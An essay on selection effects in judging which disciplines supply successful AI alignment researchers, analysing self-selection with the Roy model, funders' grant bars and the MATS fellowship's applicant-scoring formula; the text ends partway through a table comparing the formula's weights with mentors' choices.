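# Selection effects among people who enter AI alignment from other disciplines

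## What a count of outsiders' achievements is meant to show

AI alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that stays under human oversight and control. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, this is difficult partly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. The field is young, and many of the people in it trained in other disciplines, such as physics, neuroscience, philosophy and economics. Funders and fellowship organisers want to know which of these disciplines to recruit from, and the most readily available evidence is a count of the people from each discipline who have done well so far.

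Suppose ten physicists move into alignment, and a few years later three of them have done notable work. Someone who sorts the field's contributors by training might conclude that physics is valuable to alignment, but the numbers could be explained equally well by only exceptional physicists getting in. Perhaps several hundred considered the move, most decided against it, and a funder who could not judge a physics paper backed only the ten with outstanding records. People like that might have done notable work in alignment even if their doctorates had been in chemistry.

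An *outsider* is a person whose main training or research before entering alignment was in a field other than machine learning (ML) or AI safety. An outsider's *home discipline* is the field they trained in, and a *disciplinary tally* counts contributions or contributors by home discipline. An outsider is *ML-fluent* if they could write, train and analyse ML systems before entering alignment. A physicist who spent her doctorate fitting neural networks to collider data is an ML-fluent outsider, but a tally that lists her under physics doesn't record her ML skills. A *screen* is any step that lets some candidates through and stops others, including a candidate's own decision whether to apply. The *bar* is the lowest measured quality at which a screen lets a candidate through.

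### Claims made for physics

Published claims are usually more careful than the invented one, though some rest on the same inference. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field works on easy problems because those yield visible results, and that newcomers avoid the hard ones because they cannot see where to begin. The main exceptions he had met were physicists, who "tend to immediately see footholds". He had in mind the sort of people who attended ILIAD, an alignment theory conference. He thought the work required roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and suggested that any physicists who joined it should form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

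Wentworth makes two different claims about physics without separating them. He writes that the level of "smarts and skills" matters and the degree does not (he has only an undergraduate degree himself), which makes a physics background a marker of ability. He also writes that years of technical study have no substitute, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, ML included, does not convey comparable general skill, which would make physics training a cause of ability. His evidence cannot separate the two, because the people at ILIAD had already heard of alignment and cared enough to attend, and many were making progress. A physicist who had looked at the problem, seen no way to make progress and gone back to condensed matter did not attend. This gap is a little odd, because the post's central argument is itself about selection. One later reviewer also disputed some of the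 post's facts, including the technical background of scholars at MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship.

Apart Research's *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, the announcement for a July 2025 hackathon, lists methods that physicists are "particularly good at", such as moving between theory, experiment and simulation, building toy models, and judging at which scale to describe a system. It calls physics "our best bet" for supplying the theory that AI safety lacks. It also warns that physics cannot answer some questions, and that terms like universality and locality may not carry over cleanly to AI systems. It does not compare physicists with statisticians or applied mathematicians, who also build toy models, though an invitation to a weekend event would not be expected to do so.

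A sentence in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) credits physicists with "significant contributions" to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how AI models compute their outputs. The contributions may well be significant, but the sentence doesn't include how many physicists tried or how people from other fields fared at the same work. Programs sometimes cite their alumni in a similar way. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2023 fellowship, which brought researchers from other disciplines into alignment, cites former fellows now at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere as part of its value to the field. Those fellows had passed the fellowship's selection and then an employer's.

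### Three questions behind one count

People use such counts to answer at least three questions, and selection damages each answer differently.

The *discipline effect* is what training in a field adds to a person's alignment work, with their general ability held fixed. Measuring it for physics would ideally mean comparing the work one person would do after a physics doctorate with the work the same person would do after, say, a statistics doctorate. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so a tally compares different people instead. If physicists had to clear a higher bar than ML graduates, those who got through would be abler on average, and they would have the better record even if physics had taught them nothing useful. Statisticians call this confounding. The worry has some basis in practice, because the scoring rules in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* discount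 research experience from a distant field, so a physicist may need more of it to reach the same score.

Applying the same bar to everyone would not entirely remove the selection effect. Physics students are selected both by their departments and by their own choice of subject, and someone who finishes a doctorate in theoretical physics was probably unusual at eighteen. A rate of three in ten also means little without another rate to compare it with. If four in ten ML graduates do notable work after passing the same screens, the physicists' record counts against recruiting physicists, or at least does not support it.

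A funder deciding whether to bring in one more physicist need not correct for selection if it keeps the same screen. It gets the selection along with the training, and either may produce the good work. But the average success rate of past entrants can mislead, because the next physicist is a *marginal entrant*, someone who only just clears the bar. Suppose the funder ranked its applicants and took the top ten, and the three who did notable work had ranked first, second and fourth. The next physicist will be number eleven, who probably resembles the ninth and tenth more than the first. If the ranking was mostly noise, however, number eleven is as likely to do notable work as any of the ten, and three in ten is a fair forecast. The value of adding a physicist therefore depends on how well the screen ranks people. It also depends on where the extra person comes from, since a funder who gives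 talks in physics departments might find someone who would have ranked second.

Grants to eminent outsiders show how much the average recipient can differ from the next person who would be funded. UK AISI received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, across mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The recipients it names include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who hold named chairs in economics at Yale and MIT. They plan to apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. If their project succeeds, that will be good evidence about Bergemann and Morris, but a funder considering a sixty-first grant would learn more from the 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded.

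Comparing people can't show whether a particular idea came from physics, because that is a question about the idea's history. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, combined statistical physics with computational neuroscience. Hinton took his first degree in experimental psychology and his doctorate in artificial intelligence, so a tally by discipline would place him outside physics, although his prize-winning work borrowed heavily from it. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a physicist became known in alignment for a piece of engineering that any good ML graduate could have done, a tally would credit physics with the achievement.

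Tracing an idea means reading what its inventors drew on and checking whether the technique already existed under another name. That check matters in interpretability, where *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers "reinvent" existing methods. Simplex, a research organisation that applies theoretical physics and neuroscience to the internal representations of neural networks, illustrates how tracing ideas differs from counting successful people. Its co-founder Paul Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and, according to MATS's profile page *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, was once a MATS scholar. Because MATS selected him, he is poor evidence about what physics training does for a typical person, but his selection has no bearing on where Simplex's methods come from.

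Some arguments for bringing in new disciplines don't rely on counting people. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes three research questions in the field and shows how philosophical tools could help with each. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, gave a talk in October 2025 that Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argues that alignment has had perhaps a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches, so a new angle has a better chance of changing things than it would in a mature field. His precedent is public-key cryptography, which rests on a small number of core ideas. He may be wrong about alignment, and he grants that the new approaches may all fail, but his argument doesn't depend on which people entered the field.

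### From hearing of the field to being counted

A physicist included in a count of outsiders' achievements may have passed through seven selection steps. Few people go through all seven, and senior academics skip several, but a common first step is hearing that alignment exists. In a review of its first fellowship, held in 2022, PIBBSS judged that it had attracted applicants well from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, less well from biology, and poorly from fields such as legal and political theory. A count of that program's successes would include few political theorists because few applied, regardless of how useful political theory is to alignment.

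Next, the outsider has to apply for funding. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-maker, recorded the physicist Jared Kaplan's view that late-stage graduate students and postdocs are less likely than more junior people to want to change careers, although there is more evidence of their talent. He thought that those who do want to leave academic physics typically want better pay, more practical work or a clearer benefit to the world. Applicants therefore already differ from the colleagues who stay behind, even before a funder reads their applications, which is known as *self-selection*.

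Then someone must pay for the switch, as UK AISI did for 60 of its applicants, and many early-career people also need a place on a fellowship. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort, or roughly one offer for every eighteen applicants. About three-quarters of MATS fellows then enter an extension of six to twelve months. The next stage is hiring, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows in its own program joined the company full-time.

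These steps select for more than ability. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who vetted applicants to his team Dovetail, told Transformer that someone he already knows is "just so much easier" to take on than a stranger he has to check from scratch. An able physicist with no friends in the field may be rejected at that point, while a less able one who knows the right people gets through.

The last screen is whether the person counting notices the work. Alignment researchers publish much of their work on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, according to Transformer. Someone who counts only what appears on those two sites could easily miss a good paper in a physics journal.

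Losses compound along such a chain. If half the candidates passed each of the seven screens, one in 128 would pass them all, and the ten physicists in the invented case would be all that remained of about 1,280. The real fractions vary widely, and nobody has measured most of them, least of all the fraction of physicists who hear of alignment and do nothing.

### How selection can hide a discipline's value

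A higher bar for physicists makes physics look better than it is. A screen for ML fluency can make a discipline look worse than it is, because it may remove the people whose methods alignment does not already have.

In the 2022 PIBBSS fellowship, projects on the foundations of aligning advanced ML systems had a harder time than the more conceptual projects on agency, complex systems and digital minds. A fellow first had to build a lot of new vocabulary to carry an insight from a field such as evolutionary biology into deep learning. The projects of this kind that went well "were strongly correlated with prior ML familiarity". The organisers therefore planned to teach more ML and to give more weight to earlier ML exposure when choosing fellows for such work.

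Favoring applicants who already think much as ML researchers do is sensible for any single project, but over several cohorts, the biologists who get in will increasingly be of this kind. A later tally might find that they perform about as well as ML graduates, and a reader might infer that biology adds nothing. But the tally would omit biologists who were turned away because their ideas had no counterpart in ML, and they would have been the best test of biology's value.

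Few programs state such a bar outright. MATS welcomes technical researchers without prior ML experience, and Anthropic asks for neither a doctorate nor an ML background and mentions successful fellows from physics and mathematics. But being eligible to apply doesn't guarantee selection, and a fellowship with only a few months for empirical projects will tend to favour people who can start work on the first day.

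Screens for quick results have much the same effect. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and drops it, while Bob picks an easy problem, gets results, and keeps his funding. An outsider who has to translate an unfamiliar method before she can use it is in Alice's position, even if the method is sound. A program that recruits outsiders can also worsen their record by holding them to a lower admission standard, since its physicists will then be weaker on average than its ML graduates.

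These distortions don't necessarily cancel out. If physicists had to clear a high bar and also be fluent in ML, the count would include many very able physicists whose alignment work drew almost nothing from physics.

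## Establish who applies and who is paid to switch

Selection into AI alignment begins with who applies, before funders reject anyone. The physicists who apply may not be the abler and more driven ones, though economists once assumed this of migrants. Williams (2015), in *Self-selection*, a set of MIT lecture slides, quotes a 1978 paper by Barry Chiswick which held that migrating for economic reasons generally pays best for "the more able and more highly motivated". Chiswick's argument depends on ability having the same effect on earnings in both countries. If the effect differs, migrants can be less able than the people who stay.

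### The Roy model

The standard model of this choice goes back to a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy, which is mostly about workers choosing between hunting rabbits and catching fish. Each worker has some skill at both, can do only one, and picks the one with the higher expected earnings, as the lecture notes *Roy Model Simple Case* explain. Borjas (1987), in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants*, applied the model to emigration, where people move if the expected gain in reward is greater than the cost of moving.

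Three physics postdocs from the same group are each deciding whether to leave for alignment. The figures below are invented, in thousands of pounds a year, and include whatever money value each postdoc puts on interesting work, standing among colleagues and doing some good. Moving costs 10. Each cell is the reward in alignment minus the reward in physics and the cost of moving, so the postdoc moves if the result is positive.

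| | Strongest physicist | Middling physicist | Weakest physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill carries over; alignment rewards it more steeply | 90 − 60 − 10 = **+20** | 55 − 50 − 10 = −5 | 20 − 40 − 10 = −30 |
| Skill carries over; physics rewards it more steeply | 60 − 90 − 10 = −40 | 50 − 55 − 10 = −15 | 40 − 20 − 10 = **+10** |
| Alignment needs a different talent | 20 − 90 − 10 = −80 | 55 − 55 − 10 = −10 | 90 − 20 − 10 = **+60** |

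If alignment rewards the same skill more steeply than physics does, only the strongest postdoc leaves, and a tally of how former physicists do in alignment makes physicists look better than they are on average. If physics rewards that skill more steeply, only the weakest leaves, and the tally makes physicists look worse. If alignment needs a different talent, the weakest physicist again leaves, but she does very well in alignment. Her physics record is unexceptional, so anyone who checked it might wrongly conclude that selection had played no part.

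The same reasoning works for a large population. Call the standard deviation of physicists' rewards *p* in physics and *a* in alignment, let *r* be the correlation between the two, and let *d* be the standard deviation of the difference, √(*p*² + *a*² − 2*rpa*). If rewards follow a normal distribution and everyone faces the same cost, the people who move differ from the average physicist by:

- in physics, *k*(*rpa* − *p*²)/*d*
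- in alignment, *k*(*a*² − *rpa*)/*d*

The factor *k* grows as fewer people move, from about 1.75 when one physicist in ten moves to about 2.67 when one in a hundred does. Movers are better than average at physics only if *r* is greater than *p*/*a*.

Suppose rewards in alignment are twice as spread out as in physics and one physicist in ten moves. If ability in the two fields has a correlation of 0.8, the movers average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean for all physicists at physics and 1.6 above it at alignment. If the correlation is 0.3, they average 0.4 below the mean at physics but still 1.5 above it at alignment. So selection can make a discipline look better than it is, even when the people who left it had mediocre records there. If rewards are instead twice as spread out in physics and the correlation is 0.8, the movers average 1.6 below the mean at physics and 0.8 below it at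 alignment.

Raising the cost of switching for everyone doesn't change the direction of selection, but it means fewer people move and those who do are more extreme. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and steeper rewards in alignment, if the cost were high enough that only one physicist in a hundred switched, the movers' advantage at alignment would rise from 1.6 to 2.4.

Studies of migration give the model some support. *Self-Selection and Internal Migration in the United States*, by Borjas, Bronars and Trejo, found that differences between states in the returns to skill were a major influence on how many people moved and how skilled they were. *Self-Selection of Emigrants*, by Borjas, Kauppinen and Poutvaara, used records for the whole Danish population and found that emigrants had earned more before leaving than people who stayed. This also fits the model, since Danish pay is fairly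 equal. Borjas's 1987 paper is more relevant to the problem with a tally. He attributed differences in US earnings between immigrants with the same measured skills to conditions in the countries they had left. By analogy, two physicists with identical CVs might turn out differently in alignment because one left physics when it had plenty of jobs and the other when it had none.

There seem to be no published estimates of *p*, *a* or *r* for physicists considering alignment. A fellowship typically pays everyone in the same role a similar stipend, while physics has permanent posts for only a few. That difference would draw weaker postdocs to alignment. But a strong fellow may later get a job at an AI company, where rewards vary widely, and that prospect could draw stronger postdocs. A physicist who moves mainly to reduce the risks from AI may not be responding to either incentive.

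### What it costs to apply

The most important thing a postdoc stands to lose by switching is probably academic standing. A physics hiring committee is unlikely to read LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), describes one attempt to bring alignment work into academic venues. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had posted their key results on steering language models to LessWrong, and the fund gave them $40,000 to turn the work into academic papers with the help of outside writers. Both papers were available as preprints when the report came out, but its lead author thought that neither had yet appeared in a conference or journal. A postdoc whose next contract depends on this year's publications can't easily wait that long to publish.

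The time needed to retrain also selects for people with savings. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives the example of a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a self-guided ML curriculum and do interpretability projects. Without a grant, those six months would be unpaid.

Applications also take time. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag logged the hours spent applying to seven programs in a round that ended around December 2025. The table also includes Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, using its organisers' estimates of application hours and acceptance rate.

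| Program | Format | Hours | References | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | in person, paid | 22 | two | about 8% (hearsay) |
| Astra | in person, paid | 17.5 | two, shared with MATS | none given |
| SPAR | online, unpaid | 9 | none | about 18% (applicant's figure) |
| LASR | in person, paid | 4, before the final interview | none | none given |
| MARS | mostly online, unpaid | 4, rejected in the second round | none | none given |
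| ERA | in person, paid | 3.5 | two, after the first round | about 1% (applicant's belief) |
| CHAI internship | in person, paid | 3, still waiting | none | none given |
| Pivotal | in person, paid | 2 to 4 | required | 3.5% (organisers' estimate, late 2025) |

Of the applicant-reported rates, only the one for MATS can be compared with an official rate, which is about 5.5% based on the organisers' figures for summer 2026.

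The seven applications took yeedrag about 60 hours, after allowing for a coding test that MATS and Astra share. A physicist would probably need longer, because yeedrag had already done an internship in red teaming (attacking AI systems to find their flaws) and published a first-author conference paper. LASR's test included two coding problems in classical ML methods and multiple-choice questions on basic ML, and even yeedrag guessed at many of the multiple-choice answers. CHAI asked applicants to implement one of three algorithms, including a standard method for splitting text into tokens. A program that doesn't require an ML degree can therefore still set a test that someone without ML practice would fail or give up on after seeing it.

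Astra and ERA require references, but evidently not from well-known alignment researchers, though a letter from one may well help. Both programs made offers to yeedrag, whose references came from a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had supervised a paper unrelated to safety.

Pivotal Research's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* sets out how someone might weigh these costs. The applicant takes the fellowship's value, including its intangible benefits, subtracts the value of what they would otherwise do, and multiplies the result by their chance of getting in. They then add £10 for what they learn by applying and subtract the value of the hours spent on the application. This calculation is close to the Roy model, but it also accounts for uncertain admission.

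Pivotal's two invented applicants illustrate how this can deter the person more likely to be admitted. An undergraduate with a 2% chance of admission, who would give up £3,000 in part-time earnings, could expect to gain about £180 by applying. A professional with a 10% chance, who would give up £16,000, could expect to lose about £20 on an ordinary fellow's stipend if the application takes three hours.

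Applying may or may not be worthwhile for a postdoc. Suppose she has a 10% chance of getting the fellowship, values it at £17,500, would give up £7,000 in salary, and would spend four hours applying, with her time valued at £20 an hour. Applying is then worth about £980 to her. If she also thinks that nine weeks away from physics would do £10,000 of damage to her academic prospects, applying is worth minus £20. A commenter on the post objected that Pivotal had counted the intangible benefits of the fellowship but not those of the applicant's current job. Pivotal accepted the point, saying it had assumed that most people would subtract one from the other.

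The hours spent on a single application matter much less than career considerations, since the fellowship itself takes more than a hundred times as long. Pivotal Research still shortened its form for the summer 2026 cohort, so that most people need less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. By then, Pivotal put its acceptance rate at "typically around 3%".

All of this assumes applicants can judge their own chances, which Pivotal doubts. It worries that promising people see the 3.5% and give up, while others ignore it. An outsider has less information about their chances than a computer science student whose friends applied last year. The outsiders who apply may therefore stand out for being confident or well informed as much as for being good.

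### The Long-Term Future Fund

A grant can cover the months of retraining and some of the lost income. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, worth just under $35 million in all, according to EA Funds, which housed it. It closed because its managers wanted to spend their time on other work. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* describes it as a place where individuals could apply without an introduction, which matters to outsiders who know nobody in the field. Granted AI's *Long-Term Future Fund grants*, a third-party copy of the fund's old page, includes training for researchers in the fund's remit and mentions no ML requirement.

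LTFF's published acceptance rates have varied widely. In April 2019 it funded 13 of 91 applications, or 14.3% (abergal, 2021, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*). From January 2022 to April 2023 it accepted 37.4% (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Over the next eleven months it accepted 159 of 825, or 19.3%. Excluding desk rejections, which managers make without a full review, the last two rates were 50.0% and 23.7%.

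The drop had a lot to do with money. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available for such projects, and raised it several more times until about September 2023. At one point it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). A physicist who applied in mid-2022 might therefore have received a grant when an equally good physicist who applied a year later did not. A tally that pools grantees from both periods combines people who were held to different standards.

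The bar also varied by research area. By early 2024 the fund had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability because it thought other funders and employers now supported that work well. Zhang and colleagues call the change mild to moderate. But physicists who retrain often go into interpretability, so the change could unintentionally raise the bar for physicists.

Applicants near the Long-Term Future Fund's threshold for funding tended to know ML already. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* lists nine fictionalised applications that managers narrowly accepted or rejected. Four were for technical AI research, and all four applicants had published before, two of them in major ML venues. None resembled a physicist asking for six months of funding to retrain. The list may be unrepresentative, and it doesn't separate the accepted applications from the rejected ones, but it suggests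 whom a retraining physicist had to compete with.

The fund's way of deciding may also have hurt outsiders, or helped a few of them. Managers leaned towards a grant if one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral, so one manager's enthusiasm could get an unfamiliar idea funded, provided that manager understood it well enough to be enthusiastic. When Linchuan Zhang assessed a biosecurity researcher, he had to rely on outside advisers more than he liked.

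Long retraining became harder to fund near the end of the Long-Term Future Fund. A commenter on its early 2025 round quoted a rule that grants had to finish by 31 August that year. EA Funds has since launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also accepts individuals but concentrates on new projects and organisations. Its founders think the field already has plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants.

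### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has a grant program for people changing careers, open to applicants at any career stage and in any country. It looks for people who have "deeply engaged" with global catastrophic risks or the long-term future, have the skills to contribute substantially, and have thought critically about how their plan would help. It doesn't require ML experience, and it gives the example of a physicist who would use the grant to gain some.

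The requirement for deep engagement favors people who have spent time around the subject. A gifted physicist who read her first alignment paper last month would struggle to meet it. Another criterion may count against some of the strongest outsiders, those with several offers, because Coefficient Giving may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support from elsewhere.

Applying takes little work. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and academic transcripts, and sometimes holds a brief interview. Open Philanthropy's older *Career development and transition funding* allowed 500 words for each text. Shorter forms should attract more busy people. They also give reviewers less to judge besides the CV and transcripts, so an applicant from an unfamiliar field may need a more obviously impressive record to succeed.

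Coefficient Giving says it will fund every application above its bar, but it doesn't publish how many people apply or how many it funds. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2022) reports about $4.8 million over two years for an earlier round of support to individuals. The program's page profiles four past recipients, from software engineering, chemistry and mathematics, chemical engineering, and constitutional law. All four found work in the field. The page includes nobody who tried the switch and went back, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

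The same funder also pays for career switches indirectly, through fellowships for people from other fields. One of these, PIBBSS, received about $1.7 million in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI sought outsiders more openly than the other two funders did. Its government grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, invites people who are only beginning to explore the subject and says that a solution will need researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI's *How to apply* says that independent teams can apply, as can anyone at a university, start-up or non-profit. Reviewers assess whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team has the expertise and track record to deliver it, but there is no stated ML requirement. Successful applicants can get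 help from experts as well as money and computing time.

Applications to the first round came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and most of the rejected applicants were turned down at shortlisting. That stage was also harder for newcomers to prepare for. Applications were open from 30 July to 10 September 2025, so an economist who had never thought about alignment had six weeks to find a well-defined problem in it. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, which could have helped newcomers more while they were preparing their initial applications.

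These grants also change the choice that the Roy model describes. They can provide up to £1 million for a project at the applicant's own university, so a professor can work on alignment without resigning. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, has one with her colleague Surya Ganguli to make AI training more predictable, using an optimisation method she helped develop. She has given up very little academic standing to do it. The strongest physicists have the most to lose from leaving, so a scheme that lets them stay can attract people whom a fellowship would not. The scheme pays in arrears, which makes it harder for someone with no institution to support them. Counting Silverstein with a former postdoc living on a retraining grant would combine people who made very different sacrifices.

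### What the funders do not publish

None of these three funders publishes figures on rejected applicants by field, so the awards can't show whether physicists were more or less likely to win one than other applicants. Suppose that 6 of the 60 Alignment Project awards went to physicists. Their success rate would be 15% if 40 of the 800 applicants were physicists, against about 7% for everyone else, but only 5% if 120 were, against about 8%.

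Success rates by field would still not show how high the bar was for each field, because a low rate for physicists might only mean that many weak physicists applied. Reviewers' scores would help more, because someone could check whether the lowest-scoring physicist to win a grant scored higher than the lowest-scoring ML graduate to win one. For LTFF, an outside researcher could at least sort the public list of grants by home discipline, although 25 of the 141 grantees in the 2023–24 report asked for anonymity and another 13 asked for no public report at all. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the successor fund, with breakdowns by cause area and grant size. It could add the home disciplines of all applicants, including those it rejects, by putting one more question on the application form.

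## Read how a general fellowship scores people from distant fields

More is public about how the MATS fellowship scores applicants than about how the funders do. An unsigned website dated 10 May 2026 has 31 analyses of how MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort. It includes the formula MATS used to rank applicants for experimental work. The formula discounts research skill gained in a distant field.

MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed that the site is its own. The unnamed author reports working from anonymised MATS records on five cohorts, and some details support this. The site's page *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* mentions that someone called Sanyu re-ran part of the scoring on older applications. MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* names the program manager who runs the application process. MATS's *Summer 2026* also gives the same approximate size for the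 round as the site, 120 fellows and 100 mentors. But no official page seems to give the formula.

The site has errors, too. In *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the education shares for summer 2026 add up to only 75%. The share of applicants with doctorates falls from 28% to 8% in one round, which looks more like missing data than a change in who applied. The commentary under the table describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but the table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. A technical note elsewhere mentions a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model may have written some of the commentary. The formula is probably more reliable, since it appears in the same form on many pages.

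### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS ran the round in three stages. The numbers below come from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* Fellows on the empirical track run experiments on AI models. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people in the right-hand column may have received their offer through another track.

| | All applicants | Chose the empirical track |
|---|---|---|
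| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 |

On the first form, applicants described their background, experience and motivation. A language model then rejected the roughly one in ten who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also advised on which mentors might suit each applicant. *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that only about 3% of the model's positive recommendations led to a ranking, but that the model rarely turned down anyone the mentors wanted.

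In the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applicants against written rubrics, partly by sorting the skills on each CV into three tiers. A skill was "familiar" if the applicant showed no practical use of it, "applied" if they had used it in a project or job, and "expert" if they had deep evidence such as publications. A physicist who had only read a textbook on neural networks would count as familiar with them. MATS combined the rubric scores for the empirical track into a *composite score*, and roughly the top 600 applicants went on to mentors. The table shows more than 600 partly because MATS made exceptions for some people, such as those with outstanding coding tests.

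In the third stage, applicants chose among *streams*, each a mentor or group of mentors with a research agenda. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. Of the 189 people on at least one stream's list, 126 received an offer and 63 went on a waiting list.

The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage, before the mentors reviewed applications. This disadvantages outsiders whose CVs need explaining. A mentor who knows some physics might see how a paper on phase transitions relates to neural networks, but the applicant has to get past the rubric first.

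### How the formula treats distant research

*A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

- composite score = 0.50 × *m* × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Here *m* is the *relevance multiplier*, which is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. It applies only to research skills.

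The multiplier depends on how well someone's experience matches the streams they want, so a physics degree doesn't automatically count as distant. MATS has since listed a stream on building theories of deep learning from simplified models, for which it asks for mathematics covering statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. A statistical physicist might count as direct for that stream and distant for one on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The site doesn't list which fields count as distant or how many empirical applicants received each label, so it's unclear how often the discount applied to physicists.

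The policy and governance tracks use a separate formula with two multipliers, one for policy relevance and one for technical relevance. According to *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, few applicants were distant on both.

Suppose two applicants to the empirical track have the same underlying scores of 3 for research skills, 2.5 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills. One has done research close to the stream's topic, and the other is a physicist whose research was distant from it. The table also includes an applicant with the same scores whose research was in an adjacent area.

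| Experience | Research skills | Technical execution | Soft skills | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × 1.00 × 3 = 1.500 | 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.875 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.450 | **2.825** |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 0.85 × 3 = 1.275 | 0.875 | 0.450 | **2.600** |
| Distant | 0.50 × 0.60 × 3 = 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.450 | **2.225** |

A gap of 0.6 could easily decide whether an applicant reaches the mentors. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives an average composite score of 2.46 for empirical applicants who reached the mentors and 1.78 for those rejected at the second stage. The direct applicant scores comfortably above the higher average, while the physicist scores between the two.

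The physicist would need a research score of 5 to draw level through research alone, since 0.50 × 0.60 × 5 is 1.5. To do it through technical execution alone, she would need 1.71 more points, for a score of 4.21. Neither seems possible, because the underlying scores presumably stop at 4, given that composite scores run from 0 to 4 and the weights add up to 1.

She therefore needs higher scores in several areas. A technical execution score of 4 and a research score of 3.25 would be enough, as would a research score of 4 and a technical execution score of about 3.36. A perfect soft skills score would close only a quarter of the gap. Raising her score in mathematics, which might be a theoretical physicist's greatest strength, from 2.5 to 4 would help even less, adding about 0.1 to the composite score. The same improvement in ML engineering would add about 0.26.

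The discount also grows with research skill. A distant applicant loses 0.2 for every point of research skill, so someone who scores 4 loses 0.8 and someone who scores 2 loses 0.4.

Distant applicants who clear the bar will therefore tend to be stronger researchers, more fluent in ML, or both, than direct applicants with the same composite score. Outsiders who already use ML get a higher score for ML engineering, and their research is more likely to count as adjacent or direct. A tally of the physicists who got through will overrepresent those whose work was already close to ML.

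### Equal at the bar but unequal in ability

Giving a physicist less credit for the same research skill can be fair. Suppose a physicist has a research score of 4 and an ML graduate has a score of 2.4, with everything else equal. The multiplier reduces the physicist's score to 2.4, so both get the same composite score. If 60% of research skill from a distant field does carry over to an alignment project, they should do equally good work. In that case, without the discount, MATS would admit some physicists who would do worse than the ML graduates it turned away.

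These two applicants have the same expected performance, but only because the physicist is a much better researcher generally, which makes up for the substantial handicap of a physics background in this example. If both are marginal entrants and do equally well, someone reading a tally might wrongly conclude that a physics background is no handicap in alignment.

The comparison could also change with time. A 40% discount might be right for a 12-week project, when the physicist is still learning which tools to use. But if 90% of her skill carried over after two years, she would perform at 3.6 while the ML graduate remained at 2.4. Counting achievements several years later would make physics look very valuable, although an ML graduate with a research score of 4 would have done slightly better.

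The multiplier might also be wrong from the start. If 80% of distant research skill carried over, the physicist would perform at 3.2, and MATS would be rejecting physicists who were better than some of the ML graduates it admitted. If only 40% carried over, she would perform at 1.6, and the discount would be too small.

### What mentors wanted

MATS chose the formula's weights by judgment. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tests them against the mentors' choices, using a logistic regression on 480 applicants who reached the third stage and had all five scores. Streams ranked 65 of these applicants, and the regression estimates how much each score helps predict who was ranked.

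| | Weight MATS used | Weight fitted to mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, after the relevance multiplier | 0.500 | 0.571 |
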